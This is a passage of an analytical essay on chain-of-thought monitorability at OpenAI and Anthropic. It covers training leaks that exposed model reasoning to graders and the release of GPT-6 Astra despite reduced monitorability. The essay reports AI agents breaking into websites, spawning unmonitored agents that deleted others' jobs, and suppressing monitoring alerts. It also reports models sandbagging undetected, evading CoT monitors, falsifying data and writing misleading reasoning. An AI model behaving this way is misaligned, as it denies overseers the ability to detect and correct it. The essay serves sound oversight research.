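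OpenAI's prior interest in the subject explains why it built the tests, but not why it began publishing the results with each new model. The position paper had asked developers to do this, and OpenAI started about eight months after the paper came out. It also added results to the system cards of older models, which had little obvious commercial value. The paper may have encouraged this, or Baker and Pachocki may have wanted to do it anyway and put their names to the paper for the same reason. A developer interested only in its reputation could easily have justified publishing nothing, because the paper asked for results only once credible tests existed. The charge that nothing changed therefore looks weak on reporting, although the paper's contribution remains uncertain. But reporting is also one of the least demanding things a developer can do for monitorability.

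### When graders saw the reasoning

Training is a harder test, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted that graders accidentally saw some of their models' reasoning.

In April 2026, Anthropic listed two exceptions to its practice of not training against CoT monitoring. The first was that it had selected some training examples from earlier models' transcripts using filters that could read the chains of thought. The second was the error that had exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning to reward code in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The error affected only office work, tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The reward code sometimes included preference models, which predict what people would like, so the model could have received higher rewards for reasoning that merely looked good.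 Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected the model, but thought it might have had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or reason without writing things down.

Anthropic published revised figures in its next risk report on 14 August. thezvi (2026) quotes them in *Anthropic Risk Report* and notes that they are lower bounds. Anthropic wrote that it had previously believed it had removed almost every source of the leak, "only to discover additional sources" when it looked again.

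Redwood Research argued that someone could have found the original error in a few hours by inspecting 100 random examples of the reward code's input. The last column of the table shows the chance that such a sample would have contained at least one exposed chain of thought, assuming that the published shares are accurate and the examples are chosen at random.

| Model | Share of training in which graders or reward code saw the CoT | Chance that 100 random examples include one |
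|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% (about 8% in April) | More than 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |

Anthropic may have measured the share for Mythos Preview differently in August, because its August figure counts only leaked episodes that were used in training. The low August figure for Opus 4.6 partly excuses the company. Redwood thought a quick inspection would have exposed the error when it first affected that model, but if that figure is right, checking a sample of 100 episodes would have missed it more than 80% of the time.

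That excuse doesn't apply to Mythos Preview or to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where a small sample would very probably have revealed the problem. Redwood also described a more thorough check, in which a developer changes only the chain of thought in a batch of episodes and sees whether the reward changes. It estimated that a process for catching most faulty tasks before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks. That is very little work for a company that wants to protect its models' reasoning. Redwood concluded that preserving monitorability had not been among Anthropic's top priorities.

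Anthropic's carelessness may not have been limited to monitorability. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much longer lapse disclosed in the same August report, even though preventing help with biological weapons is one of the company's most prominent safety goals. The CoT leaks therefore look more like part of a general problem with complicated internal systems than a sign that nobody meant to keep the promise.

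In April, Anthropic could not say whether the exposure had mattered. By August, according to thezvi, it believed that the exposure had substantially reduced the monitorability of Mythos Preview, as measured by SHADE-Arena. It had found no evidence that the model's reasoning had become less faithful.

### OpenAI's own lapse

OpenAI found its mistake by building a system to detect training on chains of thought and running it over past training runs. The system may also prevent similar errors in the future. In its review of OpenAI's account, Redwood Research reports that automated graders had seen the reasoning in 1.5% of the trajectories (full records of attempts) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood could not tell whether this share referred to all of the model's reinforcement learning or only part of it.

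When OpenAI released this model, it restated its commitment not to put direct optimization pressure on chains of thought, although graders had already seen some of the model's reasoning. Whether this broke the commitment depends on whether the reasoning affected the graders' scores. Nothing suggests that the people who wrote the announcement knew the graders had seen any of it.

OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed roughly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on its monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it deliberately put pressure on models' reasoning and found that this was not enough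 to change the properties it measured. All but one of those experiments involved more affected samples than any released model had.

Redwood mostly agreed, and its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern he would otherwise have had. He also described a harm the tests could have missed. If a model mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the graders marked it down only then, it might learn to stop mentioning this without otherwise changing its reasoning. Its monitorability score would stay the same. This would involve only about 15 trajectories in every million, which is 0.1% of 1.5% (Redwood gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). But leading models go through so much reinforcement learning that even this share might be enough to affect the model. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed some worrying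 statement of this kind at roughly 3%.

He also thought ordinary training might matter more than the accident, either through indirect pressure or because a model trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit that model's habits.

### Why outsiders cannot check this promise

Outsiders can't tell from a finished model what its graders had access to during training. If the model's reasoning omits something, they can't tell whether this is because training rewarded the reasoning directly, because rewarding the answers put indirect pressure on the reasoning, or because the model didn't need to write it down. To find out, they would have to inspect the reward code and the data it processed, which companies treat as trade secrets.

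Davies and Bearman reached the same conclusion when they scored their 21 indicators. They gave optimization pressure on the chain of thought the highest mark for how informative it is and the lowest for whether outsiders can verify it. They therefore left it out of the five indicators they ask developers to report, so a company could receive full marks throughout their audit without disclosing what it rewards.

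Even well-informed outsiders have misjudged developers' training practices. When Redwood criticised Anthropic's lapses, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought free from optimisation, but OpenAI later disclosed that graders had seen some of them. Redwood's later review depended heavily on OpenAI's cooperation. The company shared a draft, discussed it in detail and added answers to the reviewer's most important questions, but withheld the scale of its reinforcement learning. The reviewer wrote that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing what to report.

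The companies also have trouble checking. Anthropic, for example, kept finding new leaks. If it had given outsiders the assurance its managers once believed, it would have misled them without lying.

### Whether the paper changed training

In March 2025, before the position paper appeared, OpenAI researchers showed that penalizing a model for bad thoughts can teach it to hide them. OpenAI therefore already had a reason not to apply training rewards to a model's reasoning, so the position paper probably didn't change its policy.

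Anthropic's training process had also exposed the chain of thought of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Redwood Research attributes this to confusion within the company about whether it wanted to avoid training against the reasoning at all. By April 2026, Anthropic had a clear enough practice to list exceptions to it and call one of them an error. The position paper, which five Anthropic employees signed, may have helped settle the matter, as may OpenAI's research and METR's questions to Anthropic about the earlier exposure. It isn't clear from the timing which of these mattered most.

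These lapses are poor evidence that the promises were insincere, because both companies looked for them and published what they found. A developer that only wanted credit for a promise nobody could check would have had no need to look. But a model learns from the rewards it actually receives, so if a company can't carry out a sincere policy, the policy does little for anyone who relies on the model's reasoning.

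### A monitor that was not running

A monitor can catch misbehaviour only if it is running. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI already used CoT monitoring to catch misbehaviour in its frontier reasoning models and internal agents, and called it a practical safeguard rather than a speculative one. Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI said that an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible, and that the models were operating under reduced safeguards.

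Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI later said its CoT monitoring system would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. OpenAI had some interest in saying this, because it makes the system look effective. But the admission is also embarrassing, because it means OpenAI had a suitable safeguard and did not use it when a powerful model was given a dangerous task with fewer protections than usual.

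Nobody can rerun the incident to test OpenAI's claim. The academic Chris Potts argues that the monitor's warnings would have been imprecise and that ordinary monitoring of the computer infrastructure would have given the same information. If he is right, the incident is weaker evidence for the value of readable reasoning, but it still shows that OpenAI's oversight had a serious gap.

Guan and colleagues' April statement may have been accurate, since they didn't claim that the monitoring covered every evaluation. But it would have left readers more confident than OpenAI's practice justified. This is a good example of the weak version of the charge. It also comes closest, of all the conduct examined here, to the working definition of safety-washing, because OpenAI was getting credit for a safeguard that was absent where it would have mattered most.

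The monitoring rules that OpenAI introduced in August close this gap if the company applies them consistently. Davies and Bearman note that outside testing has since found weaknesses in monitor coverage, citing METR's October 2026 tests of OpenAI's internal monitoring.

Anthropic's monitoring also had gaps. According to thezvi, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times in an evaluation, and three of these cases involved intrusions into real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when OpenAI's incident prompted it to review its records. In a separate case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other unmonitored agents, and Anthropic noticed only because they deleted other people's jobs.

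Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company then paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and kept some high-risk ones closed until staff could review them by hand. The company also extended its offline monitoring, which reviews activity after the fact, to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

### What a running monitor can miss

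Wider coverage helps only if the monitors detect misbehaviour. Anthropic tested part of the system that monitors its reinforcement learning on examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task properly. The monitor caught about 90% of the examples often enough to classify them as severe. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor reliably caught, to make them harder to detect. After one attempt, all of them still counted as severe. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% fell below the threshold. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard, because it doesn't train its models against the monitor and so gives them no such opportunity to practise. That defence depends on keeping the monitor out of the training rewards, and Anthropic has repeatedly failed to maintain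 a similar separation for chains of thought.

A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In one of Anthropic's security incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation while taking harmful actions on the real internet. Anthropic found that the model had clear evidence that the setting was real and that its actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make the real setting more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still went ahead. A monitor that accepted the written explanation might have let it continue. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to include biased reasoning like this in their tests of monitoring uplift.

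Drift in the language of chains of thought also makes them harder to monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI published a report on agents that had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. The report included "plain-language interpretations" alongside excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals. An automated monitor may understand such text better than a person does, but people then have to trust its interpretation.

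The position paper had little to do with the spread of monitoring. OpenAI was developing CoT monitors before the paper appeared, partly because models that cheat on their tasks spoil its training, and people can't read thousands of lines of code to catch them. The large expansion of coverage came within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face and more than a year after the paper. None of the paper's three recommendations to developers specified where to run monitors, so a company could have followed all of them and still left this evaluation unmonitored.

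The paper's reasoning may have had more influence on how developers build their monitors. When Anthropic added a classifier to its reinforcement learning environments after its own incidents, it modified the design to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the classifier. Simply penalizing whatever the classifier flagged would have been quicker.

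## The release of GPT-6 Astra with less monitorable reasoning

Advice to weigh monitorability when training and releasing models requires no sacrifice from a developer until it has a valuable model with a poor monitorability result. OpenAI was in that position in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra was the most capable model it had released widely, but a monitor could learn less from its reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published this finding on 3 September and began releasing the model the same day.

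### Reports about the architecture

In early September, Amir Efrati of The Information, a technology news site, cited a person with knowledge of Astra's development in reporting that the model uses recurrent depth, which lets a model do more computation before it writes anything down. He wrote that the resulting limitation on reading the model's reasoning "isn't necessarily a significant issue with Astra", but that people inside OpenAI and across the industry worried about developers taking the technique much further. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes parts of the story.

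Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote the position paper, replied on X about four hours later. He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that CoT monitoring was becoming less reliable but attributed this to causes other than architecture.

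OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design, as Davies and Bearman point out, though its staff have come close. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that Pachocki and several colleagues complained that The Information had caused undue alarm, because OpenAI had limited its use of looped transformers to keep the model's reasoning legible. Their complaint suggests that Astra has at least some loops. But Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, would neither confirm nor deny the report. Tomek Korbak, joint first author of the position paper, who had by then moved to OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading developer trained a frontier-scale recurrent model would be "one of the darkest in the current AI era", and that this day had not come. His remark is consistent with the others only if he meant a model that does most of its reasoning internally, not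 one with a few extra loops.

If true, Pachocki's "factor of two" is reassuring about Astra. Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with made-up numbers, since OpenAI never disclosed how many layers GPT-4 had. Suppose GPT-4 had 120 layers and Astra, counting its loops, has the equivalent of 180. A competitor could have built an ordinary model with 180 layers, and nobody would have protested. But outsiders can't check the ratio without knowing both depths, and Pachocki was describing current models and made no promise about later ones.

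### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the main evidence. It reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and a much larger set of tasks that Astra can do without any chain of thought. The table gives some of the results, including two that favour Astra. A time horizon is how long a person would need to solve problems that the model solves half the time.

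| Result in the system card | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens that followed an instruction about their content | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| A similar test by the UK AI Security Institute | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon on competition mathematics without written reasoning (UK institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberately wrong answers that a CoT monitor caught after OpenAI told the model to evade detection | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
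| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Share of those tasks in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Cases in which a monitor with access to everything caught the model attacking a decoy system, on OpenAI's instruction | Not given | 100% |

The UK institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate its time horizon. The controllability figures don't have this weakness, and they show that controllability was rising before Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol followed more than nine times as many instructions as its predecessor, GPT-5.5 Thinking, which followed only 1.7% in the same test. In March, OpenAI had called low controllability reassuring.

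OpenAI also ran its usual monitorability tests, which don't encourage the model to hide anything. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol across most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap narrowed, and in several tests it largely closed. It remained in a test of destructive actions and in one on health questions. In the health test, something OpenAI had added to the question shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in Astra's chain of thought looked independent of that addition.

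Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol. This was partly real progress, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But in one test, Astra scored better because it was clumsier than Sol at concealing a violation, and OpenAI found no sign that it had tried less hard. Astra was also significantly less monitorable at most lengths when monitors saw both its reasoning and its actions. This combination matters most in practice because OpenAI's own monitoring system reads both.

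In other tests, the model was told to misbehave and avoid detection. When OpenAI asked Astra to sabotage a simulated version of its own infrastructure, a sensitive monitor with access to everything caught it almost every time. The system OpenAI actually uses sometimes failed to give the incident the highest priority, the level that pages the security team. Deliberate underperformance was much harder to catch, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model intended it. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

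Neither model could secretly solve a mathematics problem that required written reasoning while it worked on a programming task, because the monitor noticed every time. OpenAI presents this result as a limit on the danger and infers that evasion is probably a risk mainly for misbehaviour that a model can plan without writing anything down.

Mowshowitz thinks this inference goes too far. A model might benefit from writing out the innocent parts of a harmful task while leaving out the incriminating part. In medical experiments by Bürger and colleagues, models wrote out the hard part of a diagnosis but omitted a simple influence on it, which partly supports his view. OpenAI's mathematics test could not detect this kind of omission, because the reasoning the model needed to write was itself the forbidden activity.

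OpenAI also describes its findings as "largely based on adversarial evaluations", meaning those in which it told Astra to evade monitors. This is true of the most alarming results, but it makes the overall picture sound better than it is, because the standard tests, which involved no such instruction, also showed a decline. In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack the decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but didn't ask it to evade the monitor. Astra still wrote substantially less, and the monitor caught fewer of its attacks.

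### The dispute over the cause

If the decline in monitorability resulted from a choice OpenAI made, the company could reverse it, and critics could fairly blame OpenAI. A decline caused by greater intelligence would be a problem for every developer.

In the system card, OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, and "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain the rise in controllability. The second claim covers only controllability, not Astra's greater ability to work without writing, which recurrent depth would most directly improve. Korbak made a broader claim on X, attributing the whole drop in monitorability to "a jump in intelligence" and ruling out both architecture and direct pressure as causes.

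Mowshowitz thinks greater capability explains much of the decline but not all of it. He would have expected a model as capable as Astra to have a time horizon of five to nine minutes without written reasoning, but Astra's was about thirty. Controllability also rose over Astra's reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI had found in March that more reinforcement learning lowered it. As far as he knew, nobody had predicted a decline this large. These are good reasons to suspect another cause, which could be recurrent depth, some indirect pressure from training, or an accident of the kind both OpenAI and Anthropic had already admitted to. OpenAI was still investigating when it released the model.

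Mowshowitz adds that people should hope OpenAI is wrong, because if capability alone makes models harder to monitor, a company that does everything else right will still lose the ability to read its models' reasoning.

### What the outside testers concluded

Soon after the release, Rodriguez (2026) made a more serious accusation on the 80,000 Hours podcast. She claimed that testers had told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. She gave no source. The closest match is a passage in the system card about tests by Apollo Research. Astra mentioned being tested up to 50.6% of the time in those tests, which fits her phrase "around half the time".

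In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had only three days to test Astra, with access to its chain of thought for two of them, and Astra often wrote that it believed it was in a test. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

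Rodriguez's version is stronger than this. Apollo was judging only its own results, not everything OpenAI knew, and it found no more evidence that the model was dangerous than that it was safe. Her main point still holds, because Apollo declined to vouch for Astra, and one of its two reasons was the short time it had, which OpenAI could have extended by delaying the release.

The UK AI Security Institute was similarly careful. It found that Astra had capabilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it didn't test whether Astra could do so and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. It couldn't complete its monitorability tests on longer tasks with tool use. It also found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models and contained more unclear phrases. Outsiders who rely on summaries of the reasoning may have even less information, because up to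 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks.

### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI gives its reason for releasing Astra in one sentence, which appears twice in the system card. The company's alignment tests show that Astra is more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions, and this made OpenAI "confident in still deploying this model". OpenAI regards alignment as the main protection against misbehaviour in a large public release, and monitoring as an additional layer.

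Some evidence supports the claim about alignment. Astra received fewer than half as many serious flags as Sol in the simulated coding tasks. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack in which Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. But in the UK institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked software projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it.

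The bigger problem is that OpenAI needs monitorability to judge how well aligned a model is. A model may behave better than usual when it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI therefore excluded the coding tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than the other model on the rest. But this check works only if models write down their suspicions. Anthropic had already found that Claude Mythos Preview often suspected a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and Astra's reasoning leaves out more than its predecessors' did. For this reason, Mowshowitz argues that the loss of monitorability undermines several of the card's alignment findings.

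OpenAI had a second check that doesn't depend on Astra's honesty. It asked another model to compare each real coding session with its simulated version and say which was real. The judge mistook the simulation for the real session 42.6% of the time, so the simulations were fairly convincing, but this doesn't prove that Astra never noticed it was in one. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added to its alignment section that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

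Pachocki (2026) weakened the company's case further in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the launch. He wrote that the ability to check whether alignment has worked is "arguably even more important than the alignment techniques themselves", and that OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking it had been CoT monitoring. One can reconcile this with the system card, because preventing harm and learning whether prevention works are different tasks. But on Pachocki's account, OpenAI relied on Astra's alignment to justify the release just as the company's preferred way of checking alignment was getting worse.

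### A red line that the text did not contain

Some of the strongest reactions came before OpenAI had published any results. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report about recurrent depth was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the AI industry. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had signed the position paper, thought it might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". His colleague Buck Shlegeris, another signatory, was more concerned that OpenAI could push the technique further, massively increasing the recurrence and destroying CoT monitorability.

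Greenblatt was alarmed partly because he had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, made the same point to Kahn and called the use of recurrent depth "potentially reckless". Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra itself than about a precedent that other companies would follow and extend.

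Pachocki's reply calmed some of them. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had called the report "very bad if true" and afterwards welcomed what seemed to be only a small increase in hidden computation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, also a signatory, was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he did worry that developers would gradually move to using many more loops.

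Mowshowitz's view lies between these. He thinks OpenAI is "playing with matches" but has not burned the house down. He also defended the angry reaction, arguing that when nobody outside the company has reliable information, online discussion can do little better than panic over the apparent violation of a well-chosen taboo.

Other people at OpenAI doubted the taboo was worth having. Achiam argued that readable reasoning was always too fragile to be a long-term backstop for safety, and that nobody should treat it as a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation objected that a safeguard's eventual failure is no reason to break it while it still works and has no replacement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed with Achiam that readable reasoning is fragile, but thought "kicking away the rickety scaffolding before we have something better is insane". Shavit and Marcus have the better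 argument if OpenAI really was giving up readable reasoning. Achiam's point is a good reason to develop alternatives, but none yet meets the standard OpenAI would need.

Adler did not say who had drawn the red line. The position paper contains no such line. Korbak and colleagues wrote only that a developer "might consider whether to proceed" with a design that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and Astra's design doesn't clearly fit that description because the model still writes one. Yet Mowshowitz, who normally reads such documents closely, remembered this advice as a prohibition. He sums up the paper as a joint statement by researchers at the top companies telling people not to do things like this.

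In September this misreading worked against OpenAI, though such misreadings can also make a company look better. Critics held OpenAI to a stricter rule than its employees had signed, and its chief scientist felt he had to respond within hours. At least for a few days, the informal norm put more pressure on the company than the written text did.

### The three recommendations applied to Astra

The paper's first recommendation was to develop tests of monitorability, and OpenAI did this. It ran the tests it had introduced in December 2025, built new ones for sabotage and underperformance, and had outsiders run others. Korbak and colleagues also wanted the whole field to agree on standard tests, which hasn't happened. Agreement may be difficult, because when OpenAI told Astra to make itself less monitorable, its monitorability score fell. A misaligned model might therefore be able to influence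 the scores that developers use to judge it.

OpenAI also followed the second recommendation, to publish the results, methods and limitations in the system card. It gave results for individual tests as well as averages, explained which apparent improvements were not real and printed examples of Astra's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary published at launch, lists the fall in monitorability as the fifth of seven points, under its own heading. Someone who read only the summary would have learned that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. The launch announcement called Astra "our most aligned model", a kind of claim that can distract from a bad score, but the summary presented the alignment finding alongside the fall in monitorability.

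There is much less evidence that OpenAI followed the third recommendation, which was to use monitorability scores in decisions about training and deployment. OpenAI shows that it knew about the decline and names the evidence that outweighed it, which is enough to meet the paper's standard of a "holistic" assessment. But the system card doesn't explain how OpenAI weighed the decline against that evidence, or name any result that would have led it to delay the release.

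OpenAI documents even less about training. The paper's suggestion to return to an earlier checkpoint applied directly to Astra, because the model's controllability rose during reinforcement learning. In its discussion of monitorability, OpenAI doesn't explain when it noticed the rise or whether it considered releasing an earlier version. The architecture decision is the least documented. OpenAI refers to "any architectural changes" without describing them, and Pachocki promised more details later.

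Two decisions do suggest that the results had some influence. OpenAI extended its misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools, and reports that this takes significant computing power. It also had no plans to offer a mode in which Astra answers without reasoning, which would leave a monitor with only actions to read. However, OpenAI doesn't explicitly connect either decision to the fall in monitorability. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI withheld the no-reasoning mode because it didn't consider the mode worth offering, and he regrets that outsiders can't study it.

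### Candour or permission

In OpenAI's defense, it published damaging information that hardly anyone else could have obtained. Efrati's source had revealed something about the architecture, but not that Astra could follow 60.9% of instructions about its own reasoning or underperform without detection. OpenAI could also have used the condition on its promise to report monitorability as an excuse to stay silent. The publicity was predictably bad. The Stack covered the decline on launch day under the headline *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* contrasted OpenAI's past warnings with its new results, and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) treated the model as part of a threat to civilization.

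Several OpenAI employees also drew attention to the problem. Korbak wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that CoT monitoring had no good substitute. Micah Carroll, who works on the risks of AI systems that improve themselves, called Astra "an important decrease in monitorability". Employees who had made their earlier statements only to make the company look good would have had little reason to write this.

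OpenAI may deserve slightly less credit than this suggests. It had promised to report controllability, so people would easily have noticed a missing score. According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice also turns the paper's request for reporting into a filing to European regulators. But such a filing isn't public, and neither the promise nor the code required OpenAI to put the decline among its seven main points.

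The argument against the position paper is that OpenAI could follow its recommendations and still release GPT-6 Astra. The model had become substantially harder to monitor, and OpenAI could not explain why. The company also doubted that it would notice if the model deliberately underperformed, and two outside groups had run out of time. OpenAI released the model anyway and could still say that it had measured monitorability, published the results and considered them. It is hard to think of a published result that would have made the release incompatible with the recommendations. Davies and Bearman, who favour disclosure, conclude from the release that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

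These arguments don't conflict, because one is about OpenAI's honesty and the other is about what the advice requires. The release supports the safety-washing charge, because it is strong evidence that the paper's wording permits any decision a developer is likely to want. But it also counts against the idea that monitorability statements only earn a company credit. OpenAI had talked so much about readable reasoning that the decline in monitorability embarrassed it more than it would have embarrassed a company that had never mentioned the subject.

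It is harder to tell whether OpenAI would have acted differently without its statements. If it limited Astra's loops to protect the chain of thought, as its researchers told the press, it gave up some performance or efficiency to do so. Critics say developers never make that kind of sacrifice. Mowshowitz, who distrusts the company, believes OpenAI uses much less recurrent depth than it could, partly to preserve monitorability.

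But there is also an ordinary commercial explanation. As Astral Codex Ten points out, each extra loop takes computing power that the model could otherwise use to write more tokens, so for a given computing budget there is a best number of loops. That number may well be small. Developers also don't yet know how to train a model to reason through a whole problem in loops, because models learn to reason partly from human writing. So OpenAI might have stopped at the same point even if it had cared only about performance. Distinguishing the two explanations would require OpenAI's internal comparisons of models with more and fewer loops, and the reasons its staff gave at the time for choosing between them.

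### The limit and what happened next

In the system card, OpenAI put in writing the promise Pachocki made at launch not to let monitoring get worse beyond a certain point. This is firmer than anything in the position paper because it rules something out. But the card doesn't name the limit either, and it adds an exception that lets OpenAI exceed the limit if it finds new ways to show that a model stays aligned in situations unlike its training.

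The commitment also differs in scope from the position paper, which was about chains of thought. OpenAI writes that maintaining monitorability "need not be via CoT monitoring" and could depend on reading a model's internal activity or training it to confess. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee, roon, argued for this change on X, predicting that within a year such methods would be at least as good as reading chains of thought. Greenblatt doubted this, writing that internal methods might overtake CoT monitoring in that time, but only because CoT monitoring had lost nearly all its value. If he is right, OpenAI could nominally keep its commitment by moving to a weaker method, unless the limit applies to how much misbehaviour the monitors catch.

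In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki repeated that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", again without saying what would make it necessary. He acknowledged that the company's ability to rely on CoT monitoring was "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They are also becoming much more capable without writing their reasoning down.

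He also described an earlier decision as a sacrifice for monitorability. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users so that nobody would press the company to make it look presentable. In a footnote he acknowledged that OpenAI also wanted to stop competitors from training their models on it, but insisted that monitorability had been the bigger priority. Because the decision also protected OpenAI's business, it is weak evidence of sacrifice. It does show that the company was acting on its concern about monitorability before the position paper existed.

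On 10 November 2026 OpenAI published a study of its models from GPT-5 to Astra, in which it said it expected models to become harder to monitor. According to Inc. Russia's account of the study, efforts to save computing power are part of the reason. This complicates the explanation that Korbak gave at launch. Shorter reasoning caused most of Astra's decline in monitorability on the standard tests. A company that keeps its models' reasoning short to save money could choose to spend more instead, but it can do little about a decline caused only by greater intelligence.

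OpenAI has sometimes been willing to pause training or hold back a release for other safety reasons. It reported in *Path to Astra* that it had paused a large reinforcement learning run and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do in internal tests.

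OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for a reason consistent with its release of GPT-6 Astra. The company treats alignment as the main protection, so it released a model that was less monitorable but appeared better aligned, and held back a successor that failed on alignment. Holding back the successor is good evidence that OpenAI will forgo a valuable release after a bad test result, but not that a bad monitorability score would have the same effect, because the reported reason was the model's behaviour rather than difficulty reading its reasoning.

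## What can hold a developer to its words

If OpenAI followed every recommendation in the 2025 position paper, it could still release GPT-6 Astra, but not quietly. The safety-washing charge assumes that a developer's statements earn it credit and that nobody can penalize it for departing from them. The first assumption was truer in 2025 than it is now. The second depends a good deal on where the developer wrote its promise.

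### The credit

The position paper was good publicity for companies that had not signed it. FirstPrinciples' *Chain-of-thought seen as key to AI safety, but experts warn it’s fragile* (September 2025) called it "a rare moment of cooperation across competitive labs". According to the article, the paper proposed keeping AI readable "even if it means sacrificing some efficiency or performance", and the collaboration suggested that "the major labs understand this". The authors had not asked for this sacrifice, and they did not speak for their employers.

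One article, which FirstPrinciples says it wrote with the help of AI, can't show how the press in general read the paper. FirstPrinciples also questioned whether the consensus would survive competition. But better-informed readers have drawn similar conclusions. Davies and Bearman write that most frontier developers "appear to regard monitorability as important", citing the position paper and the Frontier Model Forum's brief, which names no company. If policy researchers who study the subject closely give companies credit on this basis, other people probably do too.

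OpenAI also sought some of the credit itself. The FirstPrinciples article reproduces a post in which OpenAI's X account promoted CoT monitoring as a means of oversight. A year later, OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that it "has worked to preserve and utilize chain of thought monitoring", in the same passage that disclosed the model's ability to evade monitors. Neither statement presents the paper as a company commitment, so OpenAI did not exploit that misreading as fully as it could have. Monitorability statements therefore seem to have earned credit in 2025, though probably mostly from people who already followed AI safety, and there is little sign that this credit won OpenAI customers.

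### The cost

After Astra's release, the same history counted against OpenAI. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported the next day that the model delighted its fans, but that safety experts wanted to know how it got its results. Within a week, their concerns had reached the US Senate.

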